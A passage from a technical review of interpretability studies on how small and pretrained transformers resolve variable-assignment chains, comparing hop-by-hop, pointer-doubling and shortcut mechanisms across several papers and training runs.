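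Even these figures may overstate how well the probes work. After line 1, the table contains only one assigned variable, and its name and value come just before the line break. If all 16 line breaks count equally, a probe that succeeded at the first and failed at all the others would score 6.25%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model does not store the complete table in a linearly readable form at any single position. They also suggest that it works more efficiently by tracking only the relevant bindings. It cannot do this before the last line, because the causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to the query. The model would move the 7 from line 10 to lines 12 and 14 in exactly the same way if the query were for p, and it still processes the chain from c to p when the query is for n.

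The probes more plausibly failed because the information is spread across lines. Line 12 may hold the value of l and line 14 the value of n, without any position holding both. The model can then answer any query by reading from the right line, so it doesn't need the complete table in one place. Probing each variable's line for that variable's value would be a fairer test than probing one vector for up to 16 values.

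### How general the mechanism is

There are 260 ways to pair a letter with a digit. Wu and colleagues trained another model on programs that left out 10% of these pairs, then added the missing pairs to the test. Its accuracy stayed close to the original model's throughout training. It could therefore bind a letter to a digit without having seen the two together, as expected if names and numbers have separate representations. The model had seen the letters and digits in other pairs, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new symbol.

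In a harder test, Wu and colleagues gave the original model programs with 2 to 25 lines, although it had trained only on programs with 16 assignments. It remained highly accurate as long as the answer was on line 2 or later. The longer route therefore doesn't depend on lines being at fixed positions, and its lookups still work when there are more distractors than usual.

When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, which matches the prediction about distance. In a program with 10 assignments, the colon comes only 40 tokens after the constant on line 1, so a head that attends about 64 tokens back would miss the constant.

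But the failure also reveals a gap in the general mechanism. In a ten-line program, the model follows the chain well if it starts on line 2. If the chain starts on line 1, the general mechanism apparently doesn't take over when the heuristic fails. Training did little to teach the model this, because the heuristic already produced most of these answers in programs of the usual length. Wu and colleagues write that the general mechanism overrides the heuristic when necessary, but it often fails to do so in short programs with the answer on line 1.

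The model's near-perfect test accuracy can't show this gap because every test program has 16 assignments. The model is more accurately described as having a general method for chains that start after line 1 and a default for chains that start on line 1, which works only when the program is about as long as those it trained on.

### Thirteen hops in twelve layers

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on chains of up to 13 hops, more than three times the greatest depth in training. They report high accuracy at every depth unless the answer is near the top of the program. When the answer is on line 1, they report that accuracy declines as the number of hops increases. The figure caption also describes a decline for answers on line 2, whereas the main text makes an exception only for line 1.

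The strength of this result depends on how many lines the programs had, and the paper does not state this. If they kept the usual 16 assignments, a chain of depth 13 would leave only three lines for distractors, so the root value would have to be on one of the first four lines. If it is on line 4, all later lines are part of the chain, so it is the last constant in the program. If it is on line 3, at most one other constant can come after it. A model could therefore solve many of these programs by answering with the last constant, without following any references. Answering with the root value of the longest chain would work every time, and the cubic weighting discourages this shortcut at depths 1 to 4.

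The maximum of 13 suggests that the programs had 16 assignments, because a chain that starts on line 3 could then have a depth of at most 14. But the decline for answers on line 1 fits longer programs better. The direct route copies the constant from line 1 regardless of the chain, so with 16 assignments, extra hops alone shouldn't affect it. They could still have an indirect effect if the model traces a long chain incorrectly and the wrong result overrides the correct default.

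The path traced earlier is too short for 13 hops. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, a blog post inspired by Variable Scope, interprets the study as showing that the model resolves references one layer at a time. At that rate, a chain of depth 13 would take 14 layers, but the model has 12. In the traced path, the value leaves the constant at layer 6 and reaches the query variable by layer 10, which leaves room for only about four or five hops.

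If the model isn't using a shortcut, it may be working from both ends of the chain. The value could move down four lines in layers 6 to 9 while the query position moves back one hop in each layer from 2 to 9. After layer 9, both would have reached the fifth line of the chain, the query position having gone back eight hops. One more lookup in layer 10 would then complete a chain of depth 13. This would also explain the missing signal in programs of depth 4, because the query position could collect the value from the second line of the chain without the value having to pass through the third and fourth.

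Pointer doubling is another possibility. It needs only five layers for 13 hops, so the early layers could shorten the references before the value starts to move. Wu and colleagues' tracing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they change only the root value, so they would not detect references that move through the model before the value does.

Changing a reference instead would be more informative. Suppose line 14 of the example read n=h rather than n=l, which makes the correct answer 2. An experimenter could run the model on this altered program, take the vector at the query variable just before layer 6, and put it into a run on the original program at the same point. If the answer changed from 7 to 2, that would mean the query position had begun to follow the chain before the value left line 10.

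## How the mechanism forms during training

Checkpoints from Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model show that it first learned to answer with a digit, then with a digit from the top of the program, and finally learned to follow chains.

### Three phases

| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–800 | About 12% | With some digit |
| 2 | 1,200–14,000 | Rises quickly to 56% | With the constant on line 1 or 2 |
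| 3 | From 14,000 or 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99% | By following the chain, except where line 1 holds the answer |

Each step uses 64 programs, so one pass through the 450,000 training programs takes about 7,000 steps.

In the first phase, the model learns little more than that a digit follows the colon. It favours some digits over others, but which ones it favours keeps changing. Its accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. A program has five or six constants on average, so copying one at random would score about 20%. The model therefore isn't yet limiting its choice to the digits in the program. The phase ends around step 800. Wu and colleagues raise the learning rate from zero to its peak over the first 750 steps, so the length of this phase may partly reflect the training schedule.

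The models in *In-Context Algebra* (2025), which studies another task with symbols defined in the prompt, also learned output format first. They learned to predict equals signs and commas, then to answer with some valid element almost at random, and only later to copy facts from the prompt. The order was the same across random seeds and model configurations.

In the second phase, the model relies on the early-line heuristic. The model is more than 90% accurate when the answer is on line 1 and about 65% accurate when it is on line 2. The heuristic works because the generator often puts the answer on line 1. Line 1 must hold a constant, since there is no earlier variable for it to refer to. About half the time, the next two lines also lead back to line 1. The cubic weighting then makes this chain more likely to be extended and more likely to be queried.

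During this phase, the model does better on deep chains than on shallow ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were following references. The root value of a deep chain is often on line 1 or 2, whereas a variable of depth 1 is assigned its constant directly and can be on any line.

The paper's text puts the start of the third phase at step 34,000, but its figures mark the start of the transition to that phase at step 14,000. The text also ends the second phase at step 14,000, which leaves the 20,000 steps in between outside any phase. Accuracy may have started to climb at step 14,000 and finished most of its rise by step 34,000. The model begins to follow chains after either two or nearly five passes through the training programs, depending on which step is used.

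The model trains to predict every token in a sequence of about 70, only one of which is the answer to the query. Most of the letters and digits are random, so it can't predict them well. But the generator is more likely to extend long chains, so knowing which variables belong to long chains helps to predict the right-hand side of the next line. The model may therefore learn something about tracing chains from predicting the assignments, which come before the query. Wu and colleagues did not investigate this.

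### Which positions matter first

Wu and colleagues repeated their interchange interventions on the saved checkpoints, again changing only the root value. In programs whose answer is after line 2, the interventions begin to work in an order that depends on chain depth.

At depth 1, swaps of the constant's vector as it enters layer 6 are the first to work. Swaps at the query variable in layer 10 begin to work later, and both success rates are high by step 60,000. A swap at the constant can succeed if layer 6 or any later layer reads the digit from there, whatever route the digit takes afterwards. The model therefore seems to learn to read constants from their lines before it completes the route through the query variable that it uses at the end of training.

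Chains of depth 2 follow the same pattern later in training, as the line that refers to the constant's variable becomes important. The third and fourth lines of deeper chains start to have an effect even later, and their success rates stay lower.

The delay probably occurs because later hops depend on earlier ones. A head that copies the value from the second line of a chain to the third can improve the answer only if the value has already reached the second line. Until then, training is unlikely to strengthen that head much.

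The separation between names and numbers also becomes clearer. Wu and colleagues plotted the name and number components of the vectors entering layer 6 at steps 1,200, 17,600 and 105,400. By the last checkpoint, each digit and each letter formed its own cluster. The paper doesn't make clear whether they selected the components again for each checkpoint. If they used components from the finished model, earlier checkpoints could look disorganized only because they stored the same information in other directions.

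### One heuristic stays and the other fades

Swaps at the final colon after layer 1 show that, from the start of the second phase to the end of training, the model uses the direct route from line 1. When the answer is on line 2, these swaps work only early in training, and the model later uses the route through the chain instead.

For the programs behind the second result, the paper's figure caption places the answer on line 2, while the text says only that it is not on line 1. The caption is more plausible, because other panels of the same figure already cover answers after line 2. If the caption is right, the shortcut may have slowed learning. In these programs, the second line of the chain becomes important more slowly than in programs with answers further down, where the heuristics don't help.

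Wu and colleagues do not explain why only one heuristic survives. Line 1 always holds a constant, so copying it always produces a possible answer. Line 2 holds a constant only about 30% of the time, and when it does, the constant in line 1 competes with it. The line-2 heuristic is therefore useful less often and harder to apply correctly.

They contrast the survival of the line-1 heuristic with the usual account of grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples while doing badly on new ones, and generalizes only after much more training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The finished network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Removing those frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints showed how much the network already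 depended on them.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its examples without using these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its performance on new sums didn't improve. It then lost the memorized solution, and its error on new sums suddenly dropped. This change depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok.

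Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation for why the memorized solution loses. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Above some critical dataset size, the general rule is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts the network toward it. As the theory had predicted, when Varma and colleagues continued to train a network that had already grokked, but on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorizing and did badly on new examples.

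The line-1 heuristic is also an early strategy, but it is a rule rather than a memory of particular programs. It gives correct answers for chains that start on line 1, even in programs the model has never seen, and it does not need more capacity as training programs are added. Pressure toward efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to remove it.

Weight decay was also very weak in this experiment. The optimizer, AdamW, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. Wu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.0001 and then fell to zero. Over the whole run, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 0.05%, so a heuristic that no longer helped could survive almost unchanged as long as it caused no errors. The experiment shows that a model can keep an early shortcut, but not that it would do so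 under strong weight decay.

All six of Wu and colleagues' training runs went through the three phases, with transitions at similar steps, so the phases don't depend on one particular set of starting weights. The evidence that the line-1 heuristic survives comes only from the original network.

The choice of training programs appears to matter more. The early experiments used simpler programs, which had fewer distractor chains, shorter chains, or references chosen uniformly from the earlier variables. Models could do well on these programs with shortcuts. The paper reports no accuracies or interventions for these models, so it doesn't show how close any of them came to a general method.

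### Adding numbers through variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, a preprint, followed a much smaller transformer through training on a task that combines variables with arithmetic. The model adds two operands modulo 59, and each operand can be a number or a variable. For example:

```
c=1, f=17, a=42, f+19=?
```

The answer is 36. Every variable gets its number directly, so chain depth is always 1, and addition takes the place of further hops.

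Each sequence has 16 tokens. The first 12 positions hold assignments without equals signs, such as "f 17", with padding inserted at random so that the model can't rely on fixed positions. The last four hold a plus sign, the two operands and an equals sign, where the model gives its answer. The task uses 12 variable names. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and a feedforward part only in the second layer. Exoo and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training.

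The training set excluded about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1+3 was excluded, c+3 after c=1 was too. It also never included certain variables as the first operand or certain others as the second. The trained model was 99.4% accurate on a test set of excluded pairs and 99.6% accurate on variables in new positions.

The model retrieves numbers with the two-layer lookup described earlier, with a small adjustment. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it and copies that variable's name, so 17 gets the tag f. The equals sign attends to both operands and copies f and 19. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number tagged f and to the 19. The head copies both numbers at once, and the feedforward part adds them.

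Exoo and colleagues found that the vector entering the feedforward part at the equals sign is almost exactly the sum of two contributions, one for each number. This vector is nearly the same for 3+4 as for b+c after b=3 and c=4, so the addition module doesn't need information about where the numbers came from. To test the module in isolation, the researchers built this input directly for every pair of numbers, without any sequence or attention pattern. The module gave the correct sum for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%).

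The module adds with waves, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Exoo and colleagues use an idealized version in their theory, which represents a number $n$ at frequency $j$ as $e^{2\pi i jn/N}$, with $N = 59$. Adding the representations of $n$ and $m$ and squaring the result gives

$$\left(e^{2\pi i jn/N}+e^{2\pi i jm/N}\right)^2 = e^{2\pi i j(2n)/N}+e^{2\pi i j(2m)/N}+2e^{2\pi i j(n+m)/N}$$

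To score a possible answer $k$, the module multiplies this by $e^{-2\pi i jk/N}$ and averages over all frequencies. The waves cancel unless their exponents match. When $n$ and $m$ differ, the correct sum $n+m$ scores 2, $2n$ and $2m$ each score 1, and all other answers score 0. In the trained network, the inputs to the feedforward neurons closely match the corresponding cosine waves.

### Addition first, variables later

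The model learned to add numbers before it could look them up. In the first 5,000 steps or so, it became almost perfect on sums without variables. By the end of this period, a linear probe could identify a variable from the vector at the number assigned to it about 80% of the time, so the tags had partly formed.

Accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the lookup started to work. Before the jump, the equals sign in a sum with one variable attended only to the operand that was a number. Afterward, it attended to both operands, and the second layer strongly matched each name with the same name elsewhere.

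Another jump came between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the model failed when b was the second operand, because the equals sign attended too weakly to b in the first layer to retrieve its number in the second layer. Exoo and colleagues explain that b had been excluded from this position during training, but when describing the data, they say it was excluded from the first position instead. A second training run had similar jumps at different times, but there the model had trouble with k as the first operand.

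How well the model generalized depended on the training mix. To add unseen pairs of numbers, it had to train on at least about a quarter of all possible pairs. To handle sums of two variables reliably, it needed about one such sum for every five sums without variables. Exoo and colleagues measured both thresholds after 30,000 steps, so some models below them might have learned the task with more training.

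### Why addition could help the lookup to form

Exoo and colleagues also analysed how training could produce the lookup once addition works. They considered a simplified model and sequences with one assignment, where a variable $v$ has the value $n$ and the model must compute $v+m$. The first layer already supplies the tags, and the feedforward part can already add. In the second layer, the equals sign attends mostly to $m$, with weight $\rho_1$, and slightly to $n$, with weight $\rho_2$.

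By the squaring formula, the score of the correct answer $n+m$ is proportional to $2\rho_1\rho_2$. More attention to $n$ raises this score, so the gradient strengthens attention to whatever features are present at $n$. These are the number itself, its position and its tag. The number and the position vary from one sequence to the next, and their effects largely average out. The tag always matches the name at the equals sign, so its effect accumulates. After one gradient step, the main useful change to the second layer's attention matrix is

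$$\Delta W \approx \sum_v t_v\,(t_v+p)^\top,$$

where $t_v$ is the tag for variable $v$ and $p$ marks the position of the equals sign. This term raises the attention score of a number by 2 if its tag matches the queried variable, and by 1 if it has a different tag. The lookup therefore begins to favour the right number after a single step, although all assigned numbers also receive some unwanted attention.

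The theorem assumes far more numbers and positions than variables. The experiment had 12 variables and 59 numbers but only 16 positions, so it doesn't clearly meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the equals sign already holds the name of the variable operand. In the trained model, the equals sign began to attend to variable operands only during the jump, so this part of the lookup formed at the same time as the part the theorem explains.

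The argument assumes the learning order, but it also suggests why addition might have to come first. If the feedforward part can't add yet, retrieving the right number doesn't reliably improve the answer, so training provides little signal for improving the lookup. Later hops probably lag in Wu and colleagues' model for a similar reason.

### What depends on the training data

In both studies, accuracy rises in jumps, and the models learn simple cases before those that build on them. Jin and colleagues found the same order in pretraining checkpoints of a language model, which learned single lookups before links between lines. The models also reuse components across cases. In the 12-layer model, one attention head takes part in two hops, and in the smaller model, one addition module handles both numbers and variables.

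What the models learn early depends on the data. In the assignment programs, the constant on line 1 is often the answer and always the same distance from the colon, so learning to copy it improves accuracy quickly. In the addition task, copying rarely helps because the answer is a sum and random padding changes the positions of the assigned numbers. The first skill the smaller model learned was a correct part of the final solution.

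Both models kept what they learned first. The addition module works for every pair of numbers, however the model obtains them, but the line-1 heuristic works only near the training length. Training on programs of varying length would expose this weakness and could show whether the model then extends its general method to chains that start on line 1.

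## Other models trained from scratch: step by step or in parallel

Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model moves a root value down its chain at roughly one hop per layer. It had more layers than its chains required, and it had to give only one root value per program. Other researchers have trained transformers on similar tasks with longer chains, fewer layers or more answers per program. Some of these models also take one step per layer, while others work on many parts of a chain at once or use shortcuts to avoid following it.

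### LEGO

An early example is LEGO, the task that Huang and colleagues later used for their proofs. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced it with a version in which every variable is 1 or −1 and each assignment either keeps or flips the sign:

```
a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e
```

The chain runs from a through b, e, f and d to c, with values 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1. The assignments come in random order, so d appears here before the line that defines f. The models can still resolve d because they have no causal mask and can attend to later lines. They give the value of every variable, not just one named in a query. All the assignments belong to the same chain, so there are no distractors.

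Most of the experiments used programs with 12 assignments and models with 12 layers. They compared two standard language-model architectures: BERT, in which each layer has its own weights, and ALBERT, a looped transformer that applies one layer 12 times. Starting from random weights, both learned to resolve new programs with chains as deep as those in training.

To test deeper chains, Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct values for only the first six variables of each chain during training, then tested the models on all 12. Training and test programs were the same length, so no token positions were new at test time. ALBERT was nearly perfect at depths 7 and 8 and better than chance at depth 9. BERT was only slightly better than chance at depth 7 and failed beyond it. A narrower BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT failed even at depths it had trained on, so ALBERT's smaller parameter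 count doesn't explain the difference.

If one pass through a looped model's layer resolves one hop, the model has an advantage because the next pass can resolve the next hop with the same weights. Linear probes gave some support for this pattern. The depth at which they could read variables' values grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in ALBERT, and less regularly in BERT. ALBERT also did better on deeper chains when the number of passes varied randomly between 6 and 12 during training. Such variation favours a solution that leaves resolved values unchanged during any extra passes. Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on the models' internal states, so the evidence for a loop is indirect.

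### Association and manipulation

BERT did much better on deeper chains, and learned faster, when it started from its pretrained weights. Replacing the equals and minus signs with arbitrary tokens made no difference, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from having learned what those signs mean during pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues found a better explanation in the attention patterns of pretrained BERT before any training on LEGO. Some heads attend from a token to its other occurrences, wherever they are, which the paper calls association. Others attend to nearby tokens, which it calls manipulation. Resolving `b=-a` takes both. Association brings the value of `a` from the line that defines it to the `a` in this line, and manipulation moves that value to `b`, where the sign flips.

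If the model alternated between the two, each hop would take two layers. The tagging step of the two-layer lookup has to happen only once for the whole program, so the model could save a layer per hop by using manipulation for that step.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues took BERT with random weights and trained two heads in every layer to produce these attention patterns on random sequences of tokens. The model then learned LEGO about as well as pretrained BERT, although it had never seen any language. Pretraining seems to have helped mainly by supplying useful ways to move information. Accuracy varied considerably between runs, but looped and pretrained models did better in every run the paper shows.

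### A shortcut from the end of the chain

The last variable of a LEGO chain is easy to find because it appears only once, while every other variable appears twice. Its value depends only on the number of minus signs in the program, so a model can work it out without following any references. The example has two minus signs, an even number, so c is 1.

Models trained from random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others. Accuracy on it later dropped, then rose again together with accuracy on the remaining variables, as if the models had replaced the shortcut with a method that worked for the whole chain. Zhang and colleagues think the final method still relies on the shortcut in models that fail on deeper chains. These models jump to the end of the chain and then work inward from both ends, which is possible because a sign flip can be undone.

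Further experiments showed that the shortcut hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of models on the values at depths 1 to 5, and another set on the same values plus the one at depth 12. Despite the extra information, the second set did worse just beyond depth 5, at depth 6 for BERT and depth 7 for ALBERT. Pretrained models, and those with the two ready-made attention patterns, did not learn the last variable early and apparently avoided the shortcut.

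Counting minus signs would not work if the program had a second chain, a branch or a repeated line. The distractor chains in Wu and colleagues' programs rule out this shortcut, although their model learned another one at line 1.

In the preprint *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) examined how such a shortcut affects later learning. They trained BERT and ALBERT on three tasks in succession. Each task used a different reflection of a triangle in place of the minus sign, so the same method would work for all three. They trained the models on depths 1 to 4 and tested them on depths up to 6.

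ALBERT handled the greater depths and learned each new task faster than the one before. BERT stayed near chance at depths 5 and 6, and one of its four runs never learned the later tasks. Both models forgot the earlier tasks completely, but smaller versions with six layers and one head per layer mostly retained them when training included 1% of the old examples.

The harder test was to combine what the models had learned separately. Redman and colleagues trained the smaller models on tasks with one element in common, then tested them on chains that mixed elements from different tasks. At depth 5, ALBERT scored about 35%, little better than chance. Replaying old examples raised this to nearly 60%, compared with 85% for an ALBERT model trained on mixed chains from the start. Gradually introducing mixed chains closed most of the remaining gap. BERT, given the same gradual training, still did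 worse than a BERT model trained on mixed chains throughout. Since the gradual training ended with the full task, BERT's early training had apparently made that task harder to learn.

Redman and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that became entrenched. In ALBERT, the tokens of each line attend mostly to the preceding line of the chain, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, all lines attend to one token in the first line. But attention patterns don't show what information that token holds, and earlier layers could have moved almost any information there. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown causally that ALBERT's attention implements a loop, and the same is true of BERT's shortcut.

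### Many lines at once

LEGO also gave an early sign that models don't need a separate layer for each hop. Zhang and colleagues trained models with fewer than 12 layers on chains of depth 12 and found that the number of layers required grew more slowly than the depth. Pretrained BERT, which has 12 layers, resolved chains of depth 20 after training on the values of the first 14 variables. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT might not be following the chain one step at a time, but they did not identify its method. Pointer doubling would explain the result, and some way of counting signs might too.

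*More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* provides clearer evidence because its task has no signs to count. The blog post names no author and dates its own tests to July 2025. It writes assignments from left to right, so c>u sets u to c:

```
...0>c;1>f;3>p;c>u;u>s;s>n;...
```

Each program has 150 assignments in four chains that never branch. There are only 26 letters, so a chain can reuse a letter once no chain ends in it. The model has to find the most recent assignment to a name, unlike in programs that set each variable once. It must give the root value at every variable, on both sides of every assignment. The models had two to five layers with one or two attention heads each.

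| Layers | Accuracy, one head | Accuracy, two heads | Depth at which accuracy starts to fall (two heads) | Depth at which it reaches chance (two heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | About 11 | About 30 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.98 | Low 20s | Not given |

Guessing among the four root values would score 0.25. The shallow models have low overall accuracy mainly because most assignments are deep in a chain. Only 12 of the 150 have a depth of 3 or less.

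Accuracy by depth is more informative. A five-layer model that followed one hop per layer could resolve a depth of only 5. Pointer doubling without a separate query handles depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 with two, three, four and five layers, respectively. The trained models do somewhat better, and from three layers on, the depth they can handle roughly doubles with each added layer.

The attention maps of the five-layer, two-head model show how it resolves the lines. In layer 1, the c in c>u attends to the earlier c in 0>c and picks up the location where c received its value. In layer 2, it uses this location to attend directly to the 0, while the u beside it attends to the c. In layer 3, u attends to the 0 as well. The model performs the same steps on the other lines at the same time.

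On deeper lines, the left-hand variable attends to its parent line and copies whatever that line holds by then, as in pointer doubling. The right-hand variable reaches the same state one layer later. Once a token holds a number, it attends mostly to itself.

By the post's estimate, this circuit should cover only eight hops with five layers. The attention maps suggest one reason the model does better. When consecutive lines belong to the same chain, as in c>u;u>s;s>n, the later variables skip the intermediate lines in layer 2 and attend to the c at the start of the run. Each new line extends one of the four chains at random, so about a quarter of lines continue the previous line's chain. If every run counted as a single link, plain pointer doubling with five layers would cover an average chain of depth 21 instead of 16. This is close to where the model's accuracy starts to fall, although chains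 with few runs should fail sooner.

The attention maps come from a single program, which the model answered without error. The post also tests the heads on this program by replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on an unrelated program. Replacing either head in layer 1 reduced accuracy to about 24%, the level of guessing. In layer 4, accuracy was 30% after replacing one head and 88% after replacing the other. These swaps show which heads the model needs, but not what information they carry, because output from an unrelated program disrupts everything a head does. The doubling in accuracy is stronger evidence for the algorithm than the swaps.

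The models also trained for different numbers of steps. In about eight days each, the two-layer, two-head model completed 889 steps and its five-layer counterpart only 279. The deeper models did better despite training for fewer steps, so unequal training is unlikely to explain the trend, but with more training they might do better than the table shows. The one-head models learned more slowly, and the three-layer one lost much of its accuracy shortly before training ended. The post reports one run for each configuration and has not been peer-reviewed.

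### Paths through a tree

Climbing a tree from a leaf to the root is the same operation as dereferencing a variable, because every node except the root has one parent, just as every variable in a chain has one parent line. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths through binary trees of 16 nodes (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*). The model receives a shuffled list of edges, a goal leaf and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

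The model writes several tokens, but it still has to follow the path internally, because it must identify which branch leads to the goal before writing the first node below the root. It does this by working upward from the goal.

In layer 1, the model copies the name of each edge's upper node to the token for its lower node, and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, a head at the last position looks up the edge between the current node and its parent, and copies the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. There are five, so together they can climb five edges. Like the lazy interpreter, the model works backward from the query, one read per layer.

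Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed this with a form of interchange intervention. If the head in layer 4 copies the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They swapped each head's outputs in this way, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

On longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, using the positions of commas and of tokens whose content has already moved elsewhere as working memory. The last position then merges these partial paths with its own. For example, the last position may have climbed from the goal G through C to B, while another position has climbed from B through E to A. Joining the two paths at B takes the model to A without climbing each remaining edge in turn. The causal mask prevents positions within the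 edge list from attending to the goal, so some of the paths they compute go unused.

Using a linear probe, Brinkmann and colleagues could read the expected pieces from these positions after layer 4 with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93%. Replacing the vectors there with ones from other trees barely changed performance on paths of up to five edges but clearly hurt it on longer paths. The model therefore uses the parallel work mainly when it has too few layers to follow the path step by step.

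As a fallback, the model's last two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves, since the path must continue through one of them unless the next node is the goal. This often gives the right answer on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has fewer branches along that path. The detailed analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root, although Brinkmann and colleagues saw similar mechanisms in other orders.

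One layer is enough to trace a path through a tree if the model writes out each step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to write the path from goal to root and also, in two stages, the path from root to goal.

### Does the training signal decide the algorithm?

The divide-and-conquer models had to give a value at every variable, whereas Wu and colleagues' model answered one query per program. A model trained only on final answers can help show whether this difference explains their different algorithms. In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on sequences of token pairs, each pair representing one link, followed by a starting token. The model had to predict only the token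 a fixed number of links from the starting token. In a three-layer model trained on two links, the first layer joins the tokens of each pair, and the last position then follows one link in each of the other two layers.

| Study | Task | Answers that training scores | Layers | Algorithm found | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chains of depth 1–4 with distractors | One queried variable, besides ordinary next-token prediction | 12 | Value passes down, about one hop per layer; direct route from line 1 | Interchange interventions |
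| Zhang and colleagues | One chain, usually of 12 signed assignments | All variables or a chosen subset | Usually 12 | Roughly one hop per layer in ALBERT; shortcut from the end in BERT | Probes, accuracy on deeper chains |
| Redman and colleagues | Successive LEGO tasks, depth 1–4 | Every variable | 6 in the models analysed | Apparent loop in ALBERT; apparent shortcut in BERT | Attention patterns |
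| *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* | 150 assignments in four chains | Every variable | 2–5 | Lines resolve themselves by doubling | Accuracy by depth, attention maps |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Paths in 16-node trees | Every node on the path | 6 | One step back per layer; merged pieces on long paths | Probes, interventions |
| Wang and colleagues | Chains with two links | Final answer only | 3 | One step back per layer | Analysis of weights |

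Expecting answers at every variable should help the model learn. Pointer doubling works only if each line looks up its own references, and scoring every variable gives each line a direct training signal to do this, while a query about one chain gives most lines none. A model that can resolve depth 4 but not depth 8 is also rewarded for reaching depth 5, whereas a single query at depth 8 gives it little to learn from. Finally, a program with 150 assignments supplies about 300 answers instead of one, so the model can learn from fewer programs.

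But a model with enough layers can also give the value of every variable by moving one hop per layer. ALBERT apparently did so on LEGO. Conversely, the path-finding model worked in parallel on long paths, although it was never trained to output the pieces it stored. Wang and colleagues likewise report parallel processing in models with fewer layers than links, even though training scored only the final answer.

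The number of layers relative to the length of the chain therefore predicts the algorithm better than the training signal does. The five-layer model had to follow chains of around 40 assignments, which are too long for any method that takes one hop per layer. Wu and colleagues' model had 12 layers for chains of at most four assignments, so doubling would have helped little. Because the two set-ups differ in both respects, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the training signal from that of the shortage of layers.

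Training on the values of more variables doesn't always lead to a better algorithm either. On LEGO, also training models on the last variable's value made them worse at following the chain, because that was the one variable they could get right without following the chain.

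## How long a chain pretrained language models can follow

Pretrained language models have far more layers than most of the models trained on assignment programs, but they aren't trained specifically for this task. In a preprint from September 2026, Jin and colleagues measured how deep a chain these models can follow when they have to answer immediately. They tested thirteen base models, which haven't had the additional training that turns language models into chat assistants. The models come from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 families and have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

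After a short sentence explaining that each line assigns a value to a variable, a program with three chains might read:

```
K = apple
T = river
M = chair
R = M
B = K
H = T
D = B
C = R
W = H
print(D)
Output:
```

D leads to B, B to K, and K to apple, so D has a depth of 3. The root values are single-token nouns. All the chains in a program have the same depth, and the letters, the nouns and the queried chain are chosen at random. This rules out some of the shortcuts that other models have learned, because answering with the constant on line 1 is correct only a third of the time and no chain is longer than the others.

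For the survey, Jin and colleagues compared only the logits of the three root values and counted an answer as correct if the right value had the highest logit. They call this measure "choice accuracy". Random guessing would score 33%.

The paper defines a model's reach as the greatest chain depth at which it is at least 80% accurate, interpolating between depths. Qwen3-8B scores 83.5% at depth 3 and 54% at depth 4, and a straight line between these points crosses 80% at depth 3.1. A reach of 3.1 means the model is at least 80% accurate at depth 3 but not at depth 4.

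### Thirteen models

Each accuracy in the table comes from 200 programs.

| Model | Layers | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 52% | 34% | 35% | 25% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 76% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 32% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 77% | 51% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 1.8 |
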